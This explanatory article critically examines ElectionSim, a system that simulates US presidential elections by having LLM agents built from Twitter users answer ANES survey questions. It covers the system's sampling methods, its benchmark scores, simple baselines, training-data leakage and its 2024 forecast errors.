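# ElectionSim: simulating US presidential elections with language-model voters

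## What is ElectionSim, and how does it build its voters?

ElectionSim is a research system that simulates US presidential elections by polling artificial voters. It uses a large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, which is trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. The researchers create each artificial voter, called a voter agent, by giving the LLM a profile of one person and having it answer survey questions as that person. They repeat the interview for tens of thousands of profiles and add up the answers by state.

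Zhang, Lin and colleagues presented the system in the paper *ElectionSim* in October 2024, shortly before that year's presidential election. Most of the team works at Fudan University in Shanghai, with co-authors at Indiana University and the University of Rochester. The corresponding authors are Zhongyu Wei of Fudan, Siming Chen and Jiebo Luo, and the political scientist Shiping Tang is a co-author. In their best run on the 2020 election, the simulated winner matched the real one in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia). However, the LLMs date from 2024, so their training text may have included the 2020 result, which would make the task much easier than predicting a future election.

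The team offers ElectionSim as an improvement on agent-based models (ABMs), simulations in which many individuals follow explicit rules or formulas and the researcher adds up their actions. Tang had helped build one. *Forecasting elections with agent-based modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which each trait of a simulated voter shifts that voter towards one side. The shift is 2 to 5 percentage points if a simple regression on past elections links the trait to the result with a p-value of 0.15 or less, and 0 to 2 points otherwise. An agent votes unless its shifts add up to exactly zero. Gao, Wang and colleagues ran each model 100 times and discarded those that missed past results by more than 10 points. They tightened the limit to 5 and then 2.5 points as they added the economy, the candidates and shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis, and they forecast with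 the remaining models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that it is hard to work a person's full background into an ABM's formulas, and that users have no good way to question the agents about a prediction. An LLM takes a background as ordinary text and replies in ordinary text, so it appears to solve both problems. But it has no voting rule that anyone can read, as an ABM does, and Gao and colleagues counted that interpretability among the strengths of their method. ElectionSim also depends on polls and social media, which Gao and colleagues deliberately excluded because they considered both subjective and thought social media was easy to manipulate.

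Researchers were already using LLMs to fill in questionnaires before ElectionSim appeared in October 2024. They call the resulting set of answers a silicon sample, or synthetic sample. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), for instance, gave GPT-3.5 demographic profiles that included race, gender, age and ideology, had it choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and compared the results with the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters before and after each presidential election. ElectionSim also uses ANES, but it bases each profile on a real person's posts and tries to make the profiles match the population of every state.

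### From 171 million tweets to a voter pool

The raw collection holds 171,210,066 tweets by 9,596,198 users, in 50 languages, dated 1 January to 29 December 2020. Zhang and colleagues grouped the tweets by user and removed posts that a language detector did not classify as English. They then kept only users with more than 30 posts and sampled 30 posts from each to serve as that person's history.

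The last filter targets spam and advertising accounts, which tend to repeat themselves. It uses the Jaccard similarity of two posts, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Two posts of ten distinct words each, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. For each user, the researchers sampled five posts, compared them pair by pair, and dropped the user if the average similarity exceeded 0.28, so an automated account that varies its wording passes. The printed formula sums 20 comparisons but divides by 25, which would put the real cut-off at 0.35.

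The remaining 1,006,517 users, about one in ten of those in the collection, form the voter pool, with 30 posts each. They post unusually often. The average user in the raw collection contributed about 18 tweets, so a threshold of 30 removes most ordinary users and everyone who only reads. Matching the pool to a state's mix of ages and parties doesn't correct for this, since a 50-year-old Republican who posts often may differ from one who doesn't. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later merged this pool into one of ten million users.

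The lack of location data is a bigger problem. The team lists only the user's ID and name and each tweet's ID, text, time and language. A user is assigned to Pennsylvania when the sampling procedure picks that profile for the state and the researchers write the state's name into the prompt. Nothing in the design prevents the same user from also representing an Ohio voter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some English posts may come from users in other English-speaking places, such as the UK. An agent's prompt may therefore combine 30 posts about British politics with an instruction to act as a voter in Georgia. How often this happens is unknown.

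### Guessing who the users are

ElectionSim needs each Twitter user's gender, age, race, ideology and party, but posts come without these labels. Labeling a million posting histories with a large commercial LLM would be expensive, so the team used three such models to label a small sample and trained cheaper models to reproduce their labels.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read the histories of the 10,000 users in the sample and picked a category for every attribute. The majority answer became the training label. The researchers then trained five classifiers, one per attribute, and ran them over the whole pool. Each classifier was built from Longformer, a smaller language model that can take in up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at once. The table lists the categories, the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report in the SocioVerse paper for classifiers of this design,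 and ElectionSim's source for each attribute's distribution in the states.

| Attribute | Categories in the voter pool | Classifier accuracy | Source of state totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | male, female | 87.5% | Census Bureau, 2022 |
| Age | 18–35, 36–65, over 65 | 90.2% | Census Bureau, 2022 |
| Race | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic | 77.9% | Census Bureau, 2022 |
| Ideology | liberal, moderate, conservative | 81.0% | ANES, 2020 |
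| Party | Democrat, Republican, independent, other | 84.9% | ANES, 2020 |

If errors on the five attributes were independent, only about 42 percent of users would have all five labels right. The true figure is probably higher, because a user mislabeled as a Democrat will often be mislabeled as a liberal too.

The accuracies come from a test set of only 200 users, so the figure for race has a margin of error of about six points either way. The team also used the test set to choose which saved version of each classifier to keep, which inflates the scores. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues say that human annotators checked only the cases where the three LLMs disagreed. Where all three agreed, the team treated their answer as correct, so an error they shared would go unnoticed. The SocioVerse paper gives a somewhat different account, describing a stricter check in which annotators relabelled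 users without seeing the LLMs' answers.

The five annotators, who could also look at the users' Twitter pages, agreed with one another on the disputed cases 67.23 percent of the time on average. Because these were the hard cases, the figure doesn't measure the reliability of the whole pool. But it suggests that some users' posts, and even their profile pages, don't contain enough information to classify them, and a classifier has to give an answer anyway. The annotation prompt had no category for "cannot tell", for people under 18, or for a race outside the four listed.

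### Making a sample look like a state

Because Twitter users differ from voters, ElectionSim draws users from its pool to match each state's electorate rather than at random. It takes the distribution of gender, age and race from the Census Bureau's report on voting and registration in November 2022, so its simulated 2020 electorate has the demographics of 2022. It takes ideology and party from ANES 2020, and this is the weakest part of the design.

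The ANES 2020 pre-election sample had 8,280 people (DeBell, Amsbary and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology Report for the ANES 2020 Time Series Study*). That is an average of 162 for each of 51 jurisdictions, and small states have far fewer. If the true Democratic share were 40 percent, estimates from 19 out of 20 samples of 162 people would fall between roughly 32 and 48 percent. ANES also has to weight its respondents unequally, and the average loss of precision that DeBell and colleagues report would widen that range to about 30 to 50 percent.

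Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat the ANES respondents in a state as representative of that state, on the grounds that ANES samples mailing addresses at random and stratifies by area. The methodology report describes the new addresses for 2020 as a simple random sample from a national list, which does not guarantee a representative sample in any single state. ANES advises against the practice, stating in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its samples are "intended to be representative nationally, not at the state level".

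Statisticians have had the same difficulty estimating state figures from ANES. *Computationally Efficient Deep Bayesian Unit-Level Modeling of Survey Data under Informative Sampling* (2020) reports that many state samples in the 2012 survey are extremely small and yield very poor estimates. *Causal Small Area Estimation with Survey-only Covariates* (2026) finds that direct state-level estimates of the effect of campaign contact in the 2024 survey are often unstable, and impossible for most states. Both papers use models that borrow information from other states. ElectionSim uses the raw state distributions for party and ideology, though it could have used a similar model.

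Separate totals are still not enough. Knowing that a state is 52 percent female and 35 percent Democratic does not tell you how many Democratic women it has, and ElectionSim needs that number to decide whom to draw. It estimates the combinations with iterative proportional fitting (IPF), a procedure that rescales a table repeatedly until its row and column totals match known totals. Write x_ij for the number in row i and column j, v_i for the known total of row i, and w_j for the known total of column j. IPF alternates between two operations:

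```
row step:     new x_ij = x_ij × v_i / (current sum of row i)
column step:  new x_ij = x_ij × w_j / (current sum of column j)
```

(The published formula has a slip in the index of the sums; this is the standard form.)

Suppose a survey of 100 people has 40 Democratic women, 10 Republican women, 20 Democratic men and 30 Republican men, while the real population has 60 women and 40 men, and 50 supporters of each party. The survey has 50 women and 50 men, so the row step multiplies the women by 60/50 and the men by 40/50. This corrects the gender totals but leaves 64 Democrats and 36 Republicans. The column step then multiplies Democrats by 50/64 and Republicans by 50/36, which corrects the party totals but makes the gender totals wrong again, though by less than before.

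| Stage | Dem. women | Rep. women | Dem. men | Rep. men | All women (target 60) | All Democrats (target 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Row step | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 60 | 64 |
| Column step | 37.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 54.2 | 50 |
| Second row step | 41.5 | 18.5 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 60 | 52.4 |
| Second column step | 39.6 | 19.4 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 59.0 | 50 |
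| Limit | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 50 |

IPF changes the totals but preserves the link between gender and party. In the survey, the odds of being a Democrat are 4 to 1 for women and 2 to 3 for men. In the final table, they are 2 to 1 and 1 to 3. Women's odds are six times men's in both tables. Because IPF takes this link entirely from the starting table, any error in the link carries over to the result. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which table they start from in each state when they describe the procedure.

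The real problem has five attributes instead of two. With the Census Bureau's five age bands, each state's table has 480 cells and 18 totals to match, or 918 totals over 51 jurisdictions. The voter pool has three age bands that do not line up with the Census ones, and the team's description of the sampling gives no rule for converting between them. In most cases the procedure did not converge, meaning that no amount of rescaling made all the totals fit at once. The team reports that 888 of the 918 totals came within 5 points of their targets.

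Failure to converge is a warning sign. Survey researchers use the same procedure, called raking, to weight their samples, and DeBell and colleagues got it to converge in 9 to 13 rounds on each of the national samples interviewed before the 2020 election. Empty cells are a likely cause in ElectionSim. If the starting tables come from ANES, an average of 162 respondents cannot fill even half of 480 cells, and a cell that starts at zero stays at zero because IPF can only multiply. Zhang and colleagues say that the ratios between totals remain consistent for the 30 outliers because IPF adjusts proportionally. I doubt this, because the shares of one attribute add up to 100 percent, so if one share is badly off, the ratios among them are off too.

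Five points is a lot in a swing state, though not in a safe one. In 2020, Biden won 50.61 percent of the two-party vote (the votes for the two major parties combined) in Pennsylvania and 51.42 percent in Michigan, so he cleared the halfway mark by 0.61 and 1.42 points. Suppose the fitted table for Pennsylvania had 4 points too many Democrats and 4 too few Republicans. Both totals would be within tolerance. If nearly all partisans vote for their own party, the error would move the simulated result by close to 4 points, several times the 0.61 points by which Biden cleared the halfway mark. The actual gaps in these states may be much smaller, but the published tolerance allows errors of this size.

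### The interview

The researchers use each state's table of combinations to draw matching users from the pool. In the standard run, they draw one user for every 10,000 inhabitants, or about 33,000 in all. Each agent then answers questions adapted from the ANES 2020 questionnaire.

The state-level prompt begins by placing the agent in 2020 as "a real person living in" the given state who is taking part in the ANES survey. It instructs the agent to stay in character and not to refuse an answer. It then provides a selection of the user's past posts, the personal information, a paragraph on the candidates, and the question with its options. The agent returns only the letter of its choice. For the 2020 election, the team left out posts from November 2020 onwards so that they could not reveal the result. This limits knowledge leakage (the use of information about the outcome in a supposed prediction)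 through the inputs, but it cannot remove what the LLM learned in training.

Every agent in every state gets the same paragraph about the candidates. It describes Trump through his assertive communication style, strict immigration policies, economic management and "America First" approach. It describes Biden's campaign as one of unity and healing, and adds that Kamala Harris is the first African-American and first Asian-American vice-presidential nominee of a major party. If this text biases the answers even slightly, it does so in the same direction everywhere, so adding more agents would not average the bias out.

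Each agent answers its questionnaire alone, and no answer affects another. Zhang and colleagues classify the election run in the SocioVerse paper as a single-round questionnaire, in contrast to formats where simulated users talk to each other. Other LLM simulations do model influence between agents. In *MF-LLM*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that collective decisions emerge from interactions among individuals and cannot come from adding up separate behaviours alone. This is at least partly true of elections, since people argue with their families and follow the news. Although ElectionSim is called a simulation, it has no campaign and is closer to a very large opinion poll answered by an LLM.

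Zhang and colleagues also built an interactive website for exploring the answers. Users can select a state, or only the agents who gave a particular answer to a question, and the maps and charts update to show that group. The site lists 100 random agents from the selection, with their gender, age and sample posts, and users can chat with any of them. In one published conversation, an agent with the profile of a conservative Democrat says it voted for Biden because of his experience in government and his positions on healthcare and climate change, and then picks Harris for 2024. In another, a Republican agent sticks with Trump even assuming he would neglect her main issues. Zhang and colleagues infer from this, "to some extent", that Trump's supporters are more determined.

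One agent's reply is weak evidence for a claim about Trump's voters. The chat addresses the complaint that nobody can question an agent-based model, but the explanations need careful reading. In the main runs, the agent returns only a letter, without reasons. When a visitor later asks why, the LLM writes an answer that fits the agent's profile, which may have little to do with what produced the letter.

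## How well did it reproduce the 2020 election?

Zhang and colleagues built the Poll-based Presidential Election benchmark (PPE) to test whether the agents' answers match those of real voters. One half measures how well an LLM guesses individual Americans' survey answers. The other half adds up the simulated votes in each state and compares the totals with the 2020 result.

### The benchmark

ANES asked its respondents 443 questions before the 2020 election and 511 after it. The team kept 49, on 24 topics such as immigration, abortion and health care. They removed questions that allow several answers or free text, and follow-up questions that only some respondents had to answer. They also merged answers that differed only in strength, so "agree strongly" and "agree somewhat" both became "agree", and they cut seven-point scales to three points. They combined refusals and "don't know" into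 one option and left respondents who chose it out of the scoring. Those respondents were a sizable group on some questions, though never more than 40 percent. These changes make the task easier, because the LLM only has to predict which side a respondent takes and never has to predict that someone has no view.

None of the 49 items in the published questionnaire asks whom the agent will vote for, though the state results depend on such a question. The only item on voting behavior is headed "order of major party candidate names" and offers two options, Democrat first or Republican first. In the ANES (2021) variable list, that is a technical entry for the order of the candidates' names in the interview. The team probably copied the wrong line into the appendix, but readers cannot check how they worded the vote question.

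PPE scores individual answers with two versions of a measure called F1. For a given answer option, precision is the share of the LLM's picks of that option that were correct. Recall is the share of the people who really chose the option for whom the LLM picked it too. F1 combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Micro-F1 pools all the options before applying the F1 formula. When everyone gives exactly one answer, it equals the percentage of correct predictions. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each option separately and averages the results, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 people favor a policy and the LLM predicts "favor" for all of them. Its Micro-F1 is 90. Its F1 is 95 for "favor" and 0 for "oppose", so its Macro-F1 is 47.

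### Guessing individual answers

For the individual test, the team drew 1,000 ANES respondents at random and gave the LLM 12 facts that each had reported about themselves: age, gender, race, income, education, type of area, region, employment, marital status, religion, party and ideology. The test therefore uses no tweets or guessed labels, and its profiles are richer and more accurate than those of ElectionSim's own agents.

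GPT-4o had the best Micro-F1 of the seven LLMs, at 76.16 on all questions and 81.20 on six questions the team considers closely related to voting. Its Macro-F1 was much lower, at 55.97 and 61.03, so it did badly on the less common answers. Qwen2.5-72b came within a point of GPT-4o's Micro-F1 on the voting questions (80.41) and had a far better Macro-F1 on them (79.27). With 1,000 respondents, a Micro-F1 difference of less than one point could easily be chance.

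An LLM can reach a high Micro-F1 on some of these questions by giving the popular answer. Several are about whether something is important, such as elected officials facing consequences for misconduct, and few people say no. Zhang and colleagues do not report how a rule that always picks the most common answer would score, so it is hard to judge how good 76 percent is. They found that the three LLMs they examined concentrate their state-level answers on fewer options than real respondents do, a pattern that other silicon samples share.

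To see which facts matter, the team removed them one at a time and ran GPT-4o-mini again.

| Profile and prompt | Micro-F1, all questions | Macro-F1, all questions | Micro-F1, voting | Macro-F1, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.39 | 58.18 | 80.26 | 74.72 |
| Without the date | 75.31 | 57.26 | 80.68 | 79.17 |
| Without ideology | 74.18 | 53.48 | 79.70 | 72.43 |
| Without party | 73.48 | 54.23 | 74.67 | 68.63 |

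Removing party from the voter profiles lowers the score on the voting questions by 5.6 points, ten times as much as removing ideology. This understates how much the LLM relies on partisanship, because the profiles still contain ideology, race and religion, from which an LLM can often infer the party. The team did not remove party and ideology together.

Zhang and colleagues do not compare ElectionSim with a simple rule that answers according to each respondent's party, without an LLM. Such a rule would cover most people, since only 11.8 percent of respondents were independents who leaned to neither party, according to tidy-survey-r's *ANES 2020 Derived Variable Codebook*. The six voting questions may also be unusually easy for it. The paper does not list them, but exactly five items in the questionnaire ask which party would better handle an issue, such as taxes or immigration, and the vote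 itself would make six. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) finds that LLMs do best on this kind of question, along with questions about government performance and trust in institutions, because party identification "effectively determines these positions".

If most of the score comes from the party label, the LLM is mainly predicting that people vote for their own party's candidate. It may improve predictions for independents and people who disagree with their party, but PPE does not score those groups separately. More elaborate prompts did not help much either. GPT-4o-mini's overall Micro-F1 fell from 75.39 to 73.87 when it was asked to give reasons with its answers, and to 74.64 when the profile was rewritten as a short biography.

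### From voters to states

The state test has two scores. The consistency of election result (CER) is the share of the 51 jurisdictions where the simulated winner matches the real one. The consistency of vote share (CVS) measures how far the simulated two-party vote shares are from the real ones, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues call CVS a root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of error that gives large misses extra weight. However, their text describes computing the error for each state and then averaging. With one vote share per state, that would give the ordinary average error instead.

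ElectionSim compares three ways of filling a state with agents. The simplest draws users from the pool at random. The second uses IPF to draw users who match the state's demographic and political totals. The full version also adds each user's posts to the prompt. The table gives the CER as a number of states. Because of cost, the GPT-4o-mini comparison covers only the 15 battleground states.

| LLM and method | Correct, of 51 | CVS, all | Correct, of 15 battlegrounds | CVS, battlegrounds |
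|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b, random | 26 | 0.399 | 9 | 0.386 |
| Llama3-70b, matched | 38 | 0.118 | 8 | 0.093 |
| Llama3-70b, matched with posts | 43 | 0.094 | 11 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-72b, random | 26 | 0.383 | 9 | 0.370 |
| Qwen2.5-72b, matched | 43 | 0.078 | 11 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-72b, matched with posts | 46 | 0.071 | 11 | 0.045 |
| Same, with ten times the agents | 47 | 0.070 | 12 | 0.042 |
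| GPT-4o-mini, random | – | – | 10 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o-mini, matched | – | – | 12 | 0.052 |
| GPT-4o-mini, matched with posts | – | – | 12 | 0.056 |

Random sampling did no better than calling every state for Biden, which also gives a CER of 0.510 because he won 26 of the 51 jurisdictions. In battlegrounds, where the real shares were close to half, a vote-share error of 37 points implies that nearly nine in ten agents backed the same candidate, presumably Biden.

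Matching the sample to the state brings by far the largest gain. For Qwen2.5-72b, the CER rises from 0.510 to 0.843 and the error drops from 0.383 to 0.078. The matched totals include each state's split between Democrats and Republicans, so the sampling already supplies much of the answer before the interviews begin. The team again does not report the obvious baseline, which would be to skip the interviews and predict the result from the party totals alone.

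The posts add less. With them, Qwen2.5-72b gets 46 states right instead of 43, a CER of 0.902, but no additional battlegrounds. They help Llama3-70b more and don't help GPT-4o-mini. The million posting histories are the most distinctive part of ElectionSim, but their benefit in battleground states depends on the LLM.

In the largest run, the team drew one user per 1,000 inhabitants, or about 300,000 agents. This run got one more state right and lowered the error by 0.001. If random sampling had caused most of the error, using ten times as many agents would have reduced it by about two thirds. The error must therefore come mainly from the profiles, the state totals or the LLM itself. Even the best run misses battleground vote shares by about 4.2 points, several times Biden's lead over the halfway mark in Pennsylvania.

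The paper's text describes better results than its tables show. It states that Qwen2.5-72b and GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted "all state voting results" in the battlegrounds, but their battleground scores are 0.733 to 0.800, or 11 to 12 of 15 states. The introduction reports 46 of 51 states and 12 of 15 battlegrounds correct, but no single run in the table achieved both.

### A rule that copies 2016

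Most states vote for the same party every time, so a high CER is easier to get than it looks. Only Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin changed sides between 2016 and 2020. Repeating each state's 2016 winner, without using any agents, would have correctly predicted 46 of 51 contests. ElectionSim's standard run also got 46 right, and its best run got 47.

The two methods get different states wrong. All five states that changed sides were battlegrounds, so the 2016 rule gets 10 of the 15 battlegrounds right and all of the other 36. ElectionSim's best run gets 12 battlegrounds and 35 of the others right. Since it missed three battlegrounds, it must have predicted at least two of the five changes correctly. Copying the 2016 results cannot explain those correct predictions, but they involve only a handful of states.

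### The comparison with the agent-based model

Zhang and colleagues also compared ElectionSim, running on GPT-4o-mini, with the ABM of Gao and colleagues. Across six states, ElectionSim had an RMSE of 0.0439 and the ABM had one of 0.0476. The table gives the Democratic share of the two-party vote in percent, with the official 2016 results in the last column.

| State | ElectionSim | ABM | Result in 2020 | Result in 2016 |
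|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 54.1 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 49.9 |
| Ohio | 43.7 | 49.3 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| Pennsylvania | 52.8 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Indiana | 46.5 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 39.9 |
| West Virginia | 38.1 | 38.3 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Missouri | 46.0 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| RMSE against 2020, in points | 4.4 | 4.8 | | 1.7 |

Both methods predict the right winner in all six states. ElectionSim's lead of 0.4 points comes entirely from Indiana. Without that state, ElectionSim's error is 0.0434 and the ABM's is 0.0433. Gao and colleagues had also published a second set of forecasts, from models that used voters' ethnicity instead of their occupation. In the five states it covers, that set has an RMSE of 0.034, against ElectionSim's 0.033. Zhang and colleagues compare ElectionSim only with the first set.

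The ABM's result was also a real forecast. Gao and colleagues ran their final simulation on 28 September 2020 and released the numbers on 1 November, two days before the vote. ElectionSim's numbers were produced about four years later. The near tie is therefore a better result for the ABM, because ElectionSim was reconstructing an election that had already happened.

Repeating the 2016 vote shares would have beaten both, with an RMSE of 0.017. This method would do worse in a year with a large swing, and the swing between 2016 and 2020 was small, but Zhang and colleagues base their case on 2020.

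The ElectionSim paper also describes a "consistent overestimation" of the Biden vote. The simulation overestimated his share by 2 to 8 points in five of the six states, but underestimated it by 2 points in Ohio.

### Could the LLMs have known the result?

Every LLM in the test had training data from after the 2020 election. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, almost three years after the vote. The prompt names the year, the state and both tickets, which is enough for an LLM to connect an agent with a result in its training data. Nobody could have run this simulation before the election, because it also uses census totals from 2022 and 2020 ANES data that were not published until 2021.

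As a safeguard, the team left out posts from November 2020 onwards, but this does not remove anything the LLM learned about the election in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem when explaining why posts failed to help GPT-4o-mini. They suggest that the version without posts benefits from "some degree of knowledge leakage about the election within the model", while the version with posts works under time constraints. This explanation is unconvincing because both versions use the same LLM, so any leakage would affect both, and filtering posts by date cannot take anything away from a version that has no posts.

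The sentence "It's 2020" at the start of the prompt may not have kept later knowledge out. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested much more explicit instructions, which told LLMs to act as if their knowledge ended on a certain date. These worked about 82 percent of the time on questions directly about a fact from after the cutoff, but only about 19 percent of the time when the fact merely influenced the answer. For example, an LLM given a 2018 cutoff should say that the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, but one still influenced by its knowledge of the pandemic says 2021. GPT-4o succeeded on 14 to 20 percent of these indirect questions, depending on the prompt.

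ElectionSim's questions are of this indirect kind. They ask how one person in Georgia would vote, not who won the state, but the LLM's knowledge of the result can influence its answer. Better prompts reduce the problem without removing it. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the LLM restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51 to 66 percent on a filtered set of the same indirect questions. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent.

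Even a faint memory of the result can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked knowledge moves a probability forecast some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. If the original forecast has a squared error of b, the leak reduces it by b × w × (2 − w). For example, a forecast made without leakage that gives Biden a 50 percent chance in Georgia has a squared error of 0.25. If w is one half, the forecast rises to 75 percent and the error falls to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the improvement from perfect recall. In their model, leakage helps most where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. Both were true of the 2020 battlegrounds, where ElectionSim does better than the 2016 rule.

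Zhang and Stadie also prove that researchers cannot determine how much of a score comes from leakage using only past forecasts and outcomes, however many questions they add. They also need an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training ended before the events. ElectionSim had no such reference for 2020. An older LLM could have served as one, although a much weaker model would make the leakage look larger than it is.

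This doesn't prove that the LLMs recited the result, and some evidence suggests they didn't simply do so. With random sampling, the same LLMs missed the vote shares by almost 40 points despite having the same memory of 2020, so they evidently based their answers on the profiles they were given. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, which simulated the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 with 1,000 artificial people per state. The more of each profile they let an LLM invent, the further the results drifted towards the Democrats, even for 2016 and 2020, whose results the LLMs had presumably read about.

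Even if the voter profiles determine most of the simulated votes, the LLM's memory of the result may tilt the rest. *Political-LLM* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, given voter profiles from ANES 2016, leaned clearly towards the Republicans, who won that year, so a general Democratic bias cannot explain the lean. For 2020, a Democratic bias cannot be distinguished from a memory of Biden's victory, because both add votes for Biden. The same doubt applies to the simulations of the 2017 German election in *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025). The paper finds no sign of strong contamination but cannot rule out a weaker effect, and it recommends testing on elections held after the LLMs' training ended.

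## What did it forecast for 2024, and was it right?

ElectionSim forecasts the 2024 contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in an appendix. The version with this appendix is dated 3 November 2024, two days before the vote, so no LLM could have seen the result. The forecast was right about the winner in 12 of 15 battleground states, which is better than repeating the 2020 winners. But its vote shares were off by 6.7 points (RMSE), which is much worse than repeating the 2020 shares.

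### What the team published

Zhang and colleagues had no 2024 survey or census data, so they reused the state totals from their 2020 simulation, with party and ideology from 2020 and age, gender and race from 2022. They expected that no state's population would change drastically within two to four years. That assumption is reasonable for age and race but riskier for party and ideology, which can change with the political mood. Biden won about 52.3 percent of the national two-party vote in 2020, and Harris won about 49.2 percent in 2024. If party loyalties shifted along with those votes, the 2020 data would not reflect the change.

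The voter pool was out of date too. Its posts all come from 2020, so they contain a lot about the pandemic and nothing about the inflation of 2022 or Biden's withdrawal in July 2024. The appendix does not specify which LLM generated the answers, how many agents took part or whether their prompts included posts. The published prompts describe only the 2020 candidates, which matters because GPT-4o's training data, for example, ends nine months before Harris entered the race. The researchers would have had to state in the prompt that she was running.

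In a disclaimer, the team wrote that they had no intention of influencing the election and that the predictions "should not be interpreted as definitive forecasts or guarantees".

They also wrote that Harris would win eight of the 15 battlegrounds and had "a certain advantage" in the election. However, the shares in their table put her above 50 percent in only seven. The eighth is probably North Carolina, where her 47.3 percent is her highest share among the states she loses. If the other 36 contests went as they did in reality, Harris would have 282 electoral votes with North Carolina and 266 without it, short of the 270 needed to become president. On that assumption, the shares in the table pointed to a narrow Trump victory.

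### The forecast against the result

The table shows Harris's forecast share of the two-party vote in percent, next to the official returns and Biden's share in 2020. Errors are in percentage points, calculated before rounding, and a plus sign means the forecast overestimated her share.

| State | Forecast | Result in 2024 | Error | Right winner? | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 66.4 | 51.4 | +15.0 | yes | 53.7 |
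| Nevada | 61.6 | 48.4 | +13.1 | no | 51.2 |
| Virginia | 61.3 | 53.0 | +8.3 | yes | 55.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 53.2 | 49.1 | +4.1 | no | 50.6 |
| Michigan | 53.2 | 49.3 | +4.0 | no | 51.4 |
| Iowa | 46.9 | 43.3 | +3.6 | yes | 45.8 |
| Minnesota | 55.1 | 52.2 | +2.9 | yes | 53.6 |
| Colorado | 55.2 | 55.6 | −0.5 | yes | 56.9 |
| North Carolina | 47.3 | 48.4 | −1.1 | yes | 49.3 |
| Florida | 40.9 | 43.4 | −2.5 | yes | 48.3 |
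| Ohio | 41.6 | 44.3 | −2.7 | yes | 45.9 |
| Georgia | 45.2 | 48.9 | −3.7 | yes | 50.1 |
| Wisconsin | 45.6 | 49.6 | −3.9 | yes | 50.3 |
| Texas | 36.8 | 43.1 | −6.2 | yes | 47.2 |
| Arizona | 39.3 | 47.2 | −7.9 | yes | 50.2 |

Six of these states switched from Biden to Trump: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. A forecast that repeated the 2020 winners would have been right in the other nine. ElectionSim was right in those nine and in three of the six that switched. Tossing a coin for each of the six would also get three right on average.

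ElectionSim's vote shares, however, were less accurate than repeating each state's 2020 share, which would have given an RMSE of 2.5 points against ElectionSim's 6.7. Polls did better still. In the seven states usually called swing states in 2024 (Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin), the final polling averages missed the gap between the candidates by about two points, or roughly one point of Harris's share. ElectionSim's error in those states was 6.5 points.

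The two largest errors may come from the small ANES samples behind the state totals. If ANES respondents were spread in proportion to population, New Hampshire would have about 35 of them. An estimate of the Democratic share from so few people can easily be 15 points off, and the simulated vote would be off in the same direction. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the forecast missed Texas by 6 points, and Texas would have more than 700 respondents, enough to keep sampling error under 4 points.

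### Right winners, wrong shares

A forecast can get the winner right and the share badly wrong because the winner depends only on which side of 50 percent the share falls. ElectionSim was off by 15 points in New Hampshire but still picked the right winner, Harris. It exaggerated the winner's lead in ten of the 12 states it called correctly.

In close states, the direction of the error decided whether the forecast named the right winner. Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all ended within about one point of an even split, and the forecast missed each by roughly four points. The error favored Trump in Georgia and Wisconsin, which he won, and Harris in Michigan and Pennsylvania, which she lost.

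The exaggeration may come partly from LLMs favoring the likelier answer too heavily. Suppose a fifth of a state's voters are moderate independents who split 55 to 45 for Harris. An LLM that always picks the likelier answer gives her all of them, which adds 9 points to her share of the state's vote. The total is far off even though each guess is the best one the voter's profile allows. The three LLMs the team examined on the 2020 survey questions did concentrate their answers in this way.

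### The SocioVerse run

Zhang and colleagues published another election simulation in the SocioVerse paper in April 2025, five months after the 2024 vote. It still drew on the original million Twitter users. The user pool had grown to ten million, but the 9.2 million new users came from Rednote, a Chinese social network.

The results section does not name the election year, but it is almost certainly 2020, because the random-sampling scores are identical to ElectionSim's 2020 scores for all three LLMs that appear in both papers. Every LLM in the new run was released years after that election, and its training data could have included the result, so the run is a second reconstruction and not a forecast.

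Qwen2.5-72b again got 47 of 51 contests and 12 of 15 battlegrounds right, but its vote-share error fell from 7.0 points to 3.7. DeepSeek-V3 also got 47 contests right, including 13 battlegrounds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, got only ten battlegrounds right, which the team attributes to overthinking. The team points out that the simulation gets over 90 percent of states right, but repeating each state's 2016 result does too.

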